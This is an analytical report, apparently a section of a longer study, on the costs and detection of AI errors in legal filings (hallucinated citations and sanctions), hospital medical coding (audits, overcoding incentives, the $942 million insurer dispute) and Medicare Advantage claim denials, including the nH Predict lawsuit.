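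*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes a case only if a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and, with some exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed, that an opponent noticed but did not raise, or that a judge silently ignored. In July 2025, when the database had 206 cases, Charlotin told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were many more. He began collecting cases only in April 2025, so the low figures for earlier years partly reflect less searching.

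The database also counts many people who are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the database in October and found 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them, and lawyers were involved in 587. Those people cannot easily pay for a legal database, and they have no employer whose savings are at stake. For a law firm, 587 is the relevant number, and even that includes warnings as well as penalties. (Other trackers draw the line elsewhere: Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts suspected cases along with confirmed ones.)

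The only available estimate of how often courts and opponents find false citations comes from a software company. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million cases filed in American courts since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. That rate counts only documented errors, and most of the 40 million cases probably never involved an AI-drafted brief, so it doesn't measure how often AI-drafted briefs contain errors.

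### What a reversal costs

Fines are usually the smallest part of the cost. Vaquill found a sum of money in 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. In a Mississippi case, fines for four lawyers totaled $8,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026).

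Orders to pay the opponent's fees cost more because they depend on the hours the opponent worked. Sawicki (2026), in *Calif. Atty Wins $25K Fee Sanction Over AI Errors*, reports a $25,000 award for answering one faulty motion and the arguments that followed. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) mentions a Florida award of more than $85,000. The largest sum in Vaquill's data, which combine fines and fees, is $110,204.

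A client can also lose the case. According to the National Law Review, a New York judge, Katherine Failla, struck out a party's submissions and entered judgment against that party because its lawyer kept filing unchecked citations. In October 2026, in what appears to be the same case, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* gives the sum). The client's loss may be many times larger, and it is a displaced cost unless the client recovers it from the lawyer or the lawyer's insurer.

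Professional discipline can cost a lawyer more than any fine. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries, about one in five. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two immigration lawyers for six months, though only from practice in that court. A lawyer who could do no other work would lose about 1,000 hours in that time, or $120,000 at the assumed rate. Judge Aycock barred two of the Mississippi lawyers from her district's courts for two years and removed all four from the case. Both clients, whom she did not accuse of wrongdoing, had to find new lawyers who would need to learn the file from the beginning.

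The remaining cost is unpaid work, and nobody publishes figures for it. The lawyer has to correct the brief, answer the court, prepare for a hearing and reread other filings for similar errors. One of the Mississippi lawyers reviewed everything her side had filed. If this work takes 30 hours, it costs $3,600, more than the median sum in Vaquill's data.

The lawyer's conduct after discovery also affects *L*. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have punished the lawyer in *Fletcher* less if she had been more forthcoming. In California, a judge refused to punish a lawyer who had promptly corrected a brief with an allegedly invented citation, according to Law360's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026). A careless correction can make things worse. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation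 marks from fabricated quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases, and the opponents wrote to the court again.

In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, also withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors such as invented quotations. They later told the US Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity. The parties had to pay their lawyers to read and challenge the faulty rulings, then wait for new ones. Courts are not fined for such errors, so others bear almost all of the cost.

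### Whether sanctions deter

Judges have raised penalties partly because they believe that smaller ones failed. Some lawyers seem hard to deter. One lawyer in the Mississippi case apologised to Judge Aycock in January 2026 and filed more hallucinated material in a Louisiana court two months later. Judge Failla wrote that neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had stopped the lawyer before her. But such cases come to light because deterrence failed, and there is no record of the lawyers who read about a fine and then checked their citations.

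The totals are harder to interpret. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem was getting worse, and Liu and colleagues describe steady growth, although the chart they point to is cumulative and could not show a fall. Robert gives Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 as 462, 435, 376 and, for the fourth quarter up to 23 November, 117. The latest figures will grow as Charlotin finds more decisions, but the quarterly number seems to have fallen while the use of AI increased. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

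Charlotin mainly credits better models for the fall. That explanation does not fit well with the results for GPT-5.1, but it may hold for later models. Courts also issue decisions months after the filings they punish, so it is difficult to match the fall to any particular model or penalty.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves gives a rough test of whether sanctions work. Both groups use similar models, but judges punish lawyers more heavily. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York judges did not impose large fines on people without lawyers. If sanctions work, lawyers should account for a shrinking share of false-citation cases. Liu and colleagues report that their share has fallen every year, but this could also be because more people without lawyers started using AI. American cases involving lawyers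 still rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 by mid-October 2026. Sanctions probably make some lawyers more careful, but the evidence cannot show how many.

### The expected fine per filing

A fine deters only if it is likely enough to matter. Estimating the expected fine requires the number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody has counted, so the estimate below rests on assumptions. If American lawyers since 2023 have used AI to draft one filing with citations in 1% to 10% of Clio's 40 million cases, they have produced 400,000 to 4 million such filings. Vaquill does not report the total of the 158 sums, but a few large ones must pull the average above the median. If the average is between $5,000 and $15,000, the total is about $0.8 million to $2.4 million.

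| AI-assisted filings | Expected fine, low total | Expected fine, high total |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | $2.00 | $5.90 |
| 4 million | $0.20 | $0.60 |

These sums include fee awards. If the database has caught only half of the penalties, the figures double.

No published study seems to have timed a citation check. If a lawyer spends five minutes on each of 11 citations, including reading the relevant passage, the check costs about $110. If AI saves four hours of drafting, worth $480, checking takes up less than a quarter of the saving. The expected fine is at most about 1% of the saving, and even the highest figure in the table is worth only three minutes of a lawyer's time.

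Most of the risk, however, falls on lawyers who do not check their filings. If one filing in ten goes out unchecked and those filings attract all the penalties, the expected fine for an unchecked filing is ten times the average, or between $2 and $59. That is still less than the cost of a full check.

Fines are only part of *L*. On the same assumptions, between one in 68 and one in 680 unchecked filings ends in a court decision about hallucinated material. A $110 check that caught every error would therefore break even at an average loss per decision of between $7,500 and $75,000, depending on which rate is right. The median sum plus 30 hours of unpaid work comes to $6,600, slightly below that range, but losing a client or being suspended could raise the loss well into the range. Whether a full check is worthwhile for a firm that considers only its own costs therefore depends mostly on how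 many unchecked filings there are.

A simple lookup is easier to justify because it costs $22 at one minute per citation. If it prevented all the losses, it would need to save only $1,500 to $15,000 per decision to justify its cost. But it would not catch the errors in the 933 matters where someone cited a real authority for a point it did not support. Finding those errors requires reading the cases, which costs the firm more, while a client who loses because of a misread case may never learn why.

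## Medical coding: denied bills, audits and money paid back

A hospital that bills for a complication the patient never had receives extra money, and keeps it unless somebody finds the mistake. An invented legal citation, by contrast, saves a lawyer some research time but earns nothing. The cost formula counts every error as a loss, so it needs an extra term for this gain in medical coding.

### From clinical note to payment

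When a patient goes home, a coder reads the record and assigns one standard code for the main reason for the stay and others for procedures and any further conditions, called secondary diagnoses. Software uses the codes to put the stay into a payment group (formally a diagnosis-related group), which has a fixed price. Many groups have a more expensive version for patients with complications, who usually need more care, and one secondary diagnosis can move a stay into that version.

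Suppose a patient has part of the bowel removed, and the hospital is paid a base rate of $10,000 multiplied by the weight of the patient's payment group. (All these figures are invented.) The group without complications has a weight of 1.7 and pays $17,000, while the group with complications has a weight of 2.5 and pays $25,000. After the operation, a blood test shows a fall in haemoglobin. If the doctors diagnosed anaemia from blood loss and treated or monitored it, the code for anaemia belongs on the bill and adds $8,000. If they considered the same fall normal after surgery and did nothing, the code does not belong there.

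An AI scribe (also called an ambient scribe) can draft the clinical note, and AI coding software can search notes and test results for conditions to bill. Hospitals use such tools to prepare their claims, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*. In a late-2024 survey of 43 non-profit hospital respondents, 60% were testing or using ambient scribes and 45% were testing or using software that codes without a person.

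Whether a code is right also depends on who is paying. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) attributes much of the cost of American billing to payment rules and documentation requirements that differ between health plans. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) gives an example from Korea, where the public agency that reviews hospital bills may reject a diagnosis of fluid around the lungs, even a medically sound one, unless the record shows that doctors drained the fluid or gave another qualifying treatment. A model that learned only the medical coding rules would get such bills wrong.

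### How a bill comes undone

An insurer that doubts a code can deny the bill, refusing to pay until the hospital corrects or defends it. It can downcode the bill, paying as if the stay belonged in a cheaper group. Or it can pay in full, audit the records later and ask for money back. When the federal government is paying, as it does for older patients under Medicare, it can also sue under the False Claims Act and recover up to three times its loss plus a penalty for each false bill.

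The table shows how much better or worse off the hospital is after wrongly billing for anaemia than if it had billed the correct $17,000. It assumes that answering a denial or an auditor costs $300 in staff time.

| What happens to the wrong code | Hospital receives | Hospital pays out | Compared with a correct bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | $25,000 | $0 | $8,000 better off |
| Insurer downcodes the bill | $17,000 | $0 | the same |
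| Insurer denies the bill, hospital corrects it | $17,000 | $300 | $300 worse off |
| Auditor finds it a year later | $25,000 | $8,300 | $300 worse off |
| False Claims Act case | $25,000 | $24,000, plus penalties and legal costs | at least $16,000 worse off |

Insurers can also reverse correct codes. According to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), some insurers automatically reduce payments for expensive stays without reading the medical record, and often withdraw the reduction when the hospital appeals. The association represents the hospitals that lose money this way, but if it is right, a hospital's reversal rate is an even worse measure of its error rate than usual, because some of the reversed codes were correct.

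Audits become far more expensive when the auditor extrapolates, applying the error rate in a sample to every similar bill. Suppose a hospital has billed for this kind of anaemia 4,000 times. An auditor reads 100 of the records and finds 12 without support, each overpaid by $8,000. The hospital would owe $96,000 for those 12 bills. If the auditor extrapolates, it owes an average of $960 for each of the 4,000 bills, or $3.84 million, though a cautious auditor would claim somewhat less to allow for sampling error. Extrapolation therefore raises *q*, the chance that an uncaught error is reversed, from 2.5% to 100%, because the hospital also pays for about 468 errors in records the auditor didn't read.

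The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) applied this method to insurers that the government pays more for members with serious diagnoses. In its *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, the office sampled codes from BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee, estimated overpayments of about $7.8 million for 2016 and 2017, and recommended that the insurer refund them. It also told the insurer to look for similar errors before and after those years. In another audit, HHS OIG limited the refund it sought to $3.4 million because federal regulations allow extrapolated recovery only from 2018 onward.

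The False Claims Act covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes. A hospital that measures a high error rate in its coding software and keeps billing therefore runs a greater risk of liability than one that makes scattered mistakes. In March 2026, the insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle allegations under the Act about the diagnoses it had submitted.

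### How accurate models and people are

Coding an inpatient record by hand takes a professional in Taiwan 22 minutes on average. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could reduce that time. For 13 weeks, ten coders at a hospital in Kaohsiung alternated by week between coding by hand and working from the suggestions of one of three models. All three models saved time.

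The models were scored against the coders' final codes. On the trial's records, 81% of the best model's suggestions were right, and it found 75% of the codes. On the 50 most common codes, both figures were above 90%. At a second hospital, where doctors organise their notes differently, the same model's figures fell to 69% and 59%. A bill needs the whole set of codes, and if a model finds each code 75% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all five in only 24% of five-code records. Someone therefore has to check nearly every draft.

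The biggest time saving came from an older model that found only 42% of the codes on the trial's records. Coders may have got through its shorter lists faster. Dai and colleagues report that accuracy held up, but their accuracy figures are for the models' suggestions, so it's hard to tell whether the faster coders also missed more. The trial ended early because Taiwan switched to a new version of the codes. Such changes are also a problem for the models, which could not suggest codes missing from their training data, such as the one for a past Covid-19 infection.

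*Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models directly with people in Germany. In German hospitals, the surgeon assigns procedure codes after an operation and a professional coder corrects them before the hospital sends the bill. The researchers gave the reports of 100 brain tumour operations to GPT-4o and to CodeMedic, a version of GPT adapted for medical coding, and used two standards. "Sufficient" codes contain the right basic procedure and nothing that an insurer could challenge, while "optimal" codes also include every extra that might raise the payment.

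| | Sufficient | Optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Professional coders | 100% | 94% |
| Surgeons | 99% | 69% |
| CodeMedic | 89% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | about the same as surgeons |

Most of the surgeons' errors came from forgetting to record that they had monitored the patient's nerves during the operation, which costs the hospital money. The models mostly chose the code for the wrong procedure. They often billed for a skull repair when the surgeon had only put the removed piece of bone back, and they sometimes made up codes.

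The human figures are not a general error rate for coders, because this type of operation is easy to code and the study covered one hospital. The Korean hospital in Shin and Hwang's study provides another measure of coding errors. Over a year, its software checked 17,138 diagnoses and stays against the payer's rules, and coders confirmed 50 errors among the items it flagged, or 0.3% of everything checked. That is a minimum, because the rules covered only a few types of diagnosis and the coders were judging their own department's work.

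The models in these tests are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. The gap between models and professional coders is probably smaller now, but nobody seems to have published a comparison using current models. A better model will still lack a payer's private rules unless somebody supplies them.

### What the saved labour is worth

Lehmann and colleagues estimate that coding an operation takes a senior doctor three minutes, worth €2.91. By the break-even formula, unchecked CodeMedic would stop saving money once an error cost more than about €29 on average, or about €14 for GPT-4o, even if the software were free. German insurers have a sample of bills reviewed, and a wrong code can lead to both a lower payment and a fine. If reviewers caught one error in ten, an average loss of €290 per caught error would cancel CodeMedic's saving. In practice the professional coder would catch most of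 the errors first, but the coder's time would then add to the cost.

Inpatient records take longer to code, so AI can save more labour on each one. At an assumed $30 an hour, 22 minutes of coding costs $11. If AI halves the time, the hospital saves $5.50 per stay. If each denial or audit costs $300 to answer, one extra in every 55 stays cancels that saving. The $300 is an assumption because hospitals report their costs in aggregate. The American Hospital Association puts the cost of seeking payment for care already provided at $43 billion in 2025 (Southwick, 2026, *Hospitals spent $43 billion to get payments from insurers*), but that total doesn't separate denied bills from routine collection.

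It can cost less to find errors before billing. The screening software at the Korean hospital flagged 576 items in a year, of which 50 were real errors. Coders spent an estimated one to one and a half hours a week reviewing the flags, or about the same time per real error found. Flags about whether a condition was already present on admission were right 24% of the time, compared with 3.6% for flags on the diagnoses that the payer most often denied. The hospital could save effort by tightening the rules for those diagnoses.

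### Why a wrong code can be profitable

Labour costs are a small part of the money that coding software can affect. In the example, one accepted anaemia code brings in as much as the hospital spends on coding more than 700 records by hand. Software companies advertise the potential financial gains. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites a supplier of ambient scribes that promises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician and a supplier of coding software that promises a five-to-one return.

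Money from an error belongs in the formula. If *G* is the extra payment that a wrong code brings in, the average cost of an uncaught error is

q·L − G

In the example, G is $8,000 and L, the repayment plus staff time, is $8,300. If auditors find one in ten cases of overcoding, or billing for a more serious case than the hospital treated, the hospital gains an average of $8,000 − $830 = $7,170 each time it overcodes. Overcoding would lose money only if auditors found more than 96% of the errors. Undercoding, or leaving out a code that belongs on the bill, costs the hospital the full $8,000 at once, and the insurer has no reason to mention it.

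This changes the value of checking. Suppose software codes 1,000 stays, wrongly adding the code to 30 and wrongly omitting it from another 30. Suppose also that review costs $15 per stay and catches 80% of the errors the reviewer looks for.

| What the reviewer corrects | Effect on the hospital's income | After paying for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Missed codes only | +$192,000 | +$177,000 |
| Wrong codes only | −$172,000 | −$187,000 |
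| Both | +$20,000 | +$5,000 |

A hospital that considered only its own income would tell reviewers to look just for missed codes. Its bills would then be too high, even though it could truthfully report that a person reviews every one.

Repayment alone cannot correct this incentive, because it only takes back money the hospital should never have had. If the payer finds a share *q* of errors and demands *m* times the overpayment for each, overcoding becomes unprofitable once *m·q* exceeds one. Triple damages are therefore enough only if the payer finds at least a third of the errors. Penalties for each false bill lower that share, but few cases reach court. Hospitals also have reasons other than money to code accurately. The American Hospital Association points to their legal, ethical and contractual duties and to their own auditing programmes, and a doctor or coder who knowingly adds a false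 diagnosis also takes a personal risk.

A harsher payer can produce the opposite error, undercoding. Korean hospitals learn of a denial 9 to 18 months after discharge, and they lose both the payment and part of an annual bonus for accurate coding. Shin and Hwang report that coders learn to leave out diagnoses that the agency has denied before, even when the patient clearly had the condition. The number of hospitals in the payment scheme has fallen from 98 in 2018 to 80, partly because reviews are hard to predict. An AI system trained on those coders' past work would presumably learn to undercode too.

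### The dispute over $942 million

American insurers say that AI coding has already cost them a lot. In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 31 health insurers covering more than 100 million people, estimated that more complex coding of hospital stays had added $942 million to its members' costs. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that the estimate covers 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, and that secondary diagnoses account for $653 million of it, about 70%. The total is about $4.70 per insured person per year.

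The estimate builds on earlier work by the association and its data company, which Wennberg and colleagues published in March. They counted the stays in payment groups that have a version with complications, and calculated what insurers would have paid if the share of complicated stays had remained at its earlier level. The difference between that amount and what insurers actually paid is the cost of "coding intensity". If the share rose from 50% to 55% of 1,000 stays and each complication added $8,000, the method would give a cost of $400,000. It would give the same figure whether the extra codes were false, the patients were sicker or coders had previously missed real conditions.

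The insurers compare diagnoses with treatment to argue that the patients were not sicker. Between early 2023 and late 2025, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage among patients having major bowel surgery rose by 55%, and those of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Treatment did not increase to match, according to the association, and anaemia diagnoses rose without an increase in blood transfusions.

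Hospitals and software companies reject the conclusion. The American Hospital Association says that patients are older and have more chronic disease, that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and that coding guidelines have changed. It reports that a standard index of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. It also accuses insurers themselves of upcoding, or exaggerating how sick people are, citing a 2025 report by Medicare's advisers that the practice contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. The companies that sell the tools say they are correcting years of under-documentation and blame the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

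The association's staff make more cautious claims than the headlines do. Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, told reporters that some of the increase may be correct coding, but that she thinks upcoding with the help of technology is more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Her colleague Luke Chalker said that several factors contribute and that AI tools are "playing a role" (CNBC, cited in Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA*, 2026).

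The link to AI is the weakest part of the case. As Digital Health Insights points out, the March research does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. Coding intensity had been rising well before generative AI. Wennberg and colleagues cite studies that found the same pattern in 2012–2016 and 2014–2019, when people did the coding. A convincing test would compare the same hospitals before and after they installed the software, using hospitals that had not yet installed it as a control.

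### Wrong codes and missed codes

The dispute mixes up several kinds of added code, and only some of them are errors.

| The added code | Is it an error? | What the payer loses |
|---|---|---|
| The patient did not have the condition | Yes | The whole extra payment |
| The patient had it, but it made no difference to the stay | Usually | The whole extra payment |
| The patient had it and doctors dealt with it, but coders used to leave it out | No | Nothing it did not already owe |

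Much of the trouble comes from coding conditions that did not affect the patient's care. Dai and colleagues explain that coders should include an old or additional condition only if it affected treatment or monitoring during the stay. Software that scans a patient's history or a single blood test can easily find conditions that do not meet this rule. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the newly coded diagnoses are legitimate and were previously missed, but that others raise the payment without affecting the patient's care.

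The insurers' March data contain some evidence on how large each group is. In the tenth of hospitals where the share of complicated stays grew fastest, that share rose from 46.8% in the second quarter of 2022 to 59.8% in early 2025. At the rest it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. Of the 13-point rise in the top tenth, about four points matched the rise elsewhere, about four closed the gap with other hospitals, and about four took them above the others. The first two parts would be expected if patients were getting sicker and hospitals that used to miss conditions were catching up. The last part is harder to explain that way, although selecting the hospitals with the fastest growth guarantees a steep rise to some extent.

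Anaemia after childbirth follows a similar pattern. At hospitals where the diagnosis grew by more than 30%, it rose from 4.0% of maternity stays to 12.3%, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. At the other hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. So about half of the increase in the first group only brought those hospitals level with the rest.

According to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, the comparison assumes that a patient with this diagnosis would normally receive a transfusion. But even at the hospitals without a sharp increase, about 1.1% of maternity patients had a transfusion and 8.2% had the diagnosis, so at least 86% of the diagnosed patients did not have one. Doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron, so the lack of a transfusion does not show that a particular code is wrong. A tripling of diagnoses with almost no change in treatment is still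 suspicious, and the gradual ageing of the population does not explain it.

The best evidence of wrong codes comes from reviews of the medical records. One Blue Cross insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where one diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If those cases were typical, the diagnosis was valid in fewer than 4.7% of maternity stays and invalid in at least 18.8%. The insurer chose an extreme example, used its own doctor and did not publish the sample size, so the result is weak evidence about other hospitals. It is also not known whether the hospital system used AI.

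The $942 million is therefore an estimate of how much more insurers paid because hospitals recorded more complications, not of the cost of coding errors or AI. It includes money the insurers owed, and to find out how much, an independent reviewer would need to read a random sample of the records against agreed clinical criteria, without knowing what each code was worth. The simulated review of a Boston hospital's records, which chose stays by the money at stake, could help decide which records to read next, but estimating the total requires a random sample.

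Hospitals and insurers are both buying software to dispute bills with each other, which Whaley calls an "administrative arms race". A hospital may end up using the labour its coding software saves to defend the codes. Patients also pay, through higher premiums and their share of inflated bills. A false diagnosis can stay in a patient's medical record long after the hospital has repaid the insurer, and doctors may later rely on it.

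## Insurance claims: decisions overturned on appeal

An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment keeps the money unless somebody objects. Insurers employ auditors to look for mistakes in hospital bills, but when an insurer makes a mistake, a patient, who is often very ill, or a doctor, who isn't paid for the work, has to contest it.

### From refusal to hearing

The best data come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits to about half of those entitled to them. These plans often require *prior authorisation*, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before treatment begins.

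Suppose a patient leaving hospital needs 20 days in a nursing facility at $400 a day, and the insurer wrongly refuses to pay the $8,000. The staff costs in this table are invented.

| Stage | Insurer's staff | Doctor's staff | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and denial | $20 | $40 | Waits about a day for an answer |
| Appeal to the insurer | $100 | $150 | Goes without care or pays $400 a day |
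| Outside review | $200 | $50 | The same, for longer |
| Hearing before a judge | $1,500 | $300 | May need a lawyer and may wait months or years |

If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, a health research organisation. After that, the patient has to ask for a hearing, and can then appeal to the Medicare Appeals Council and finally to a federal court.

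Compared with approving the request at once, a wrong denial costs the insurer $100 if the patient wins the first appeal and $1,800 if the patient wins at the hearing, but saves it $8,000 if the patient gives up. On these figures, wrong denials lose the insurer money overall only if more than four in five of the patients reach a hearing and win.

### How often patients appeal

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied all or part of 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, and about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

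The figures combine decisions made by people and by software, so they cannot show whether AI makes more or fewer mistakes than human reviewers.

In August 2026, KFF published figures for 2025 that look quite different, largely because it had to calculate them in another way.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | All those reporting to Medicare | The six largest, with 69% of members |
| Weighting | Every request counts equally | Insurers count in proportion to their members |
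| Denied | 7.7% of all requests | 12% of standard requests, 10% of urgent ones |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Appeals that succeeded | 80.7% | 67%, standard requests only |

Weighting insurers' denial rates by membership rather than by number of requests can by itself raise the average. In 2024, UnitedHealth Group received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 per member and denied 4.2%. If each had a million members, they would together have denied 254,000 of 4 million requests, or 6.4%. Weighting the two rates by membership gives 8.5%.

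Weighting also affects the success rate of appeals. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024, so their low success rate of 51% barely affected the overall figure. In 2025 their success rate was 40%, and it was weighted by Kaiser's membership. Some of the change may still be real, since UnitedHealth denied 17% of standard requests in 2025, but the two sets of figures are not enough to tell how much.

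In the 2025 data, appeals succeeded 47% of the time in Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% of the time in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Rates lower than Medicare Advantage's do not mean that these insurers made fewer mistakes. Medicare Advantage has automatic outside review, which the other two markets lack, and KFF cites a suggestion by the health department's inspector general that this review gives insurers a reason to look harder at the first appeal.

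### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Multiplying 11.5% by 80.7% shows that insurers overturned about 9.3% of their 2024 denials. Another 2.2% survived an appeal. Nobody tested the remaining 88.5%, which could all have been right or all wrong. If *a* is the share of denials appealed and *v* the share of appeals that succeed, and if every appeal reaches the right answer, the true share of wrong denials lies between

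a·v and 1 − a·(1 − v)

which for 2024 means between 9.3% and 97.8%.

Even the lower limit depends on what counts as an error. KFF points out that a denial may be overturned because the original request lacked necessary documents. If that explained 40% of reversals, only 5.6% of denials would be proven insurer errors.

A random audit narrows the range much more than any number of appeals can, because it includes the denials that nobody challenged. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) examined a sample of 250 prior-authorisation denials from 15 of the largest insurers, all issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors read the medical records for some of them. The reviewers judged that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Treating the files as a simple random sample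 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The audit and the appeals data together allow a rough estimate of how many unappealed denials were wrong. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of the time, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. If those reversals all corrected real errors, at most another 7% of all denials were wrong but never appealed. That is about 8% of unappealed denials, compared with more than 80% of appealed ones. If insurers reversed many denials only because they received missing paperwork, as many as 14% of unappealed denials could have been wrong.

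Patients and doctors therefore seem to appeal mostly when they have a good case, and the 80.7% success rate greatly exaggerates how often insurers are wrong. But the audit is small and predates most current AI. To estimate its own rate of wrong denials to within three percentage points, an insurer would need to review about 480 randomly chosen denials, using reviewers who did not know the original reasons. A regulator could also send random denials through the appeal process without waiting for patients to appeal.

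It would also help if insurers recorded why they reversed each decision, which would separate mistakes from missing documents, and if they reported by type of service. Medicare began testing reporting by type of service in 2026 and expects to require it from all plans in 2027.

In November 2026 UnitedHealth audited how its insurance arm writes the criteria for approving care, but not how its staff apply them, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*.

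### The nH Predict case

The best-known dispute over software's role in claim denials concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, uses it in managing care for the insurer's Medicare Advantage members.

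The families of several patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors, told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who did not. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and that the company relies on the fact that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, about two in every 1,000 denials are reversed.

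Neither figure measures nH Predict. The plaintiffs give the 90% "upon information and belief", which means that they expect to prove it later. The 0.2% comes from a KFF study of marketplace plans in 2021, a different kind of insurance. Medicare Advantage members appeal far more often, and the inspector general has since published figures for nursing facilities (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026). According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for doctors in long-term care, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission in June 2024, patients or providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

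| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Reversed per 1,000 denials | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the plaintiffs allege | 0.2% | 90% | 2 | 0.2% to 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 93 | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 171 | 17.1% to 99.1% |

The tool's alleged "90% error rate" is the success rate of appeals, not the share of its decisions that were wrong. If only two denials in 1,000 were reversed, the appeals would provide almost no evidence about whether the other 998 were correct.

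According to the American Hospital Association, the inspector general found that naviHealth handled half of the admission requests and denied 14% of those, compared with 11% when insurers decided for themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. But UnitedHealth says that naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the period studied. If so, the figures are evidence about naviHealth's decisions but not about the tool.

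UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes any decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company says the tool helps staff plan a patient's discharge and schedule a coordinator's reviews of whether the stay should continue.

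Even on this account, the tool could affect outcomes without making decisions, because it helps determine when cases are reviewed, and an earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to end coverage. Whether it does would depend on how often coordinators change the suggested date and how often the doctors approve the cases they receive.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) required the company to hand over many more documents, including some from before it adopted the tool. According to a Senate report cited in the order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it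 began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing supports the plaintiffs' suspicion, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software.

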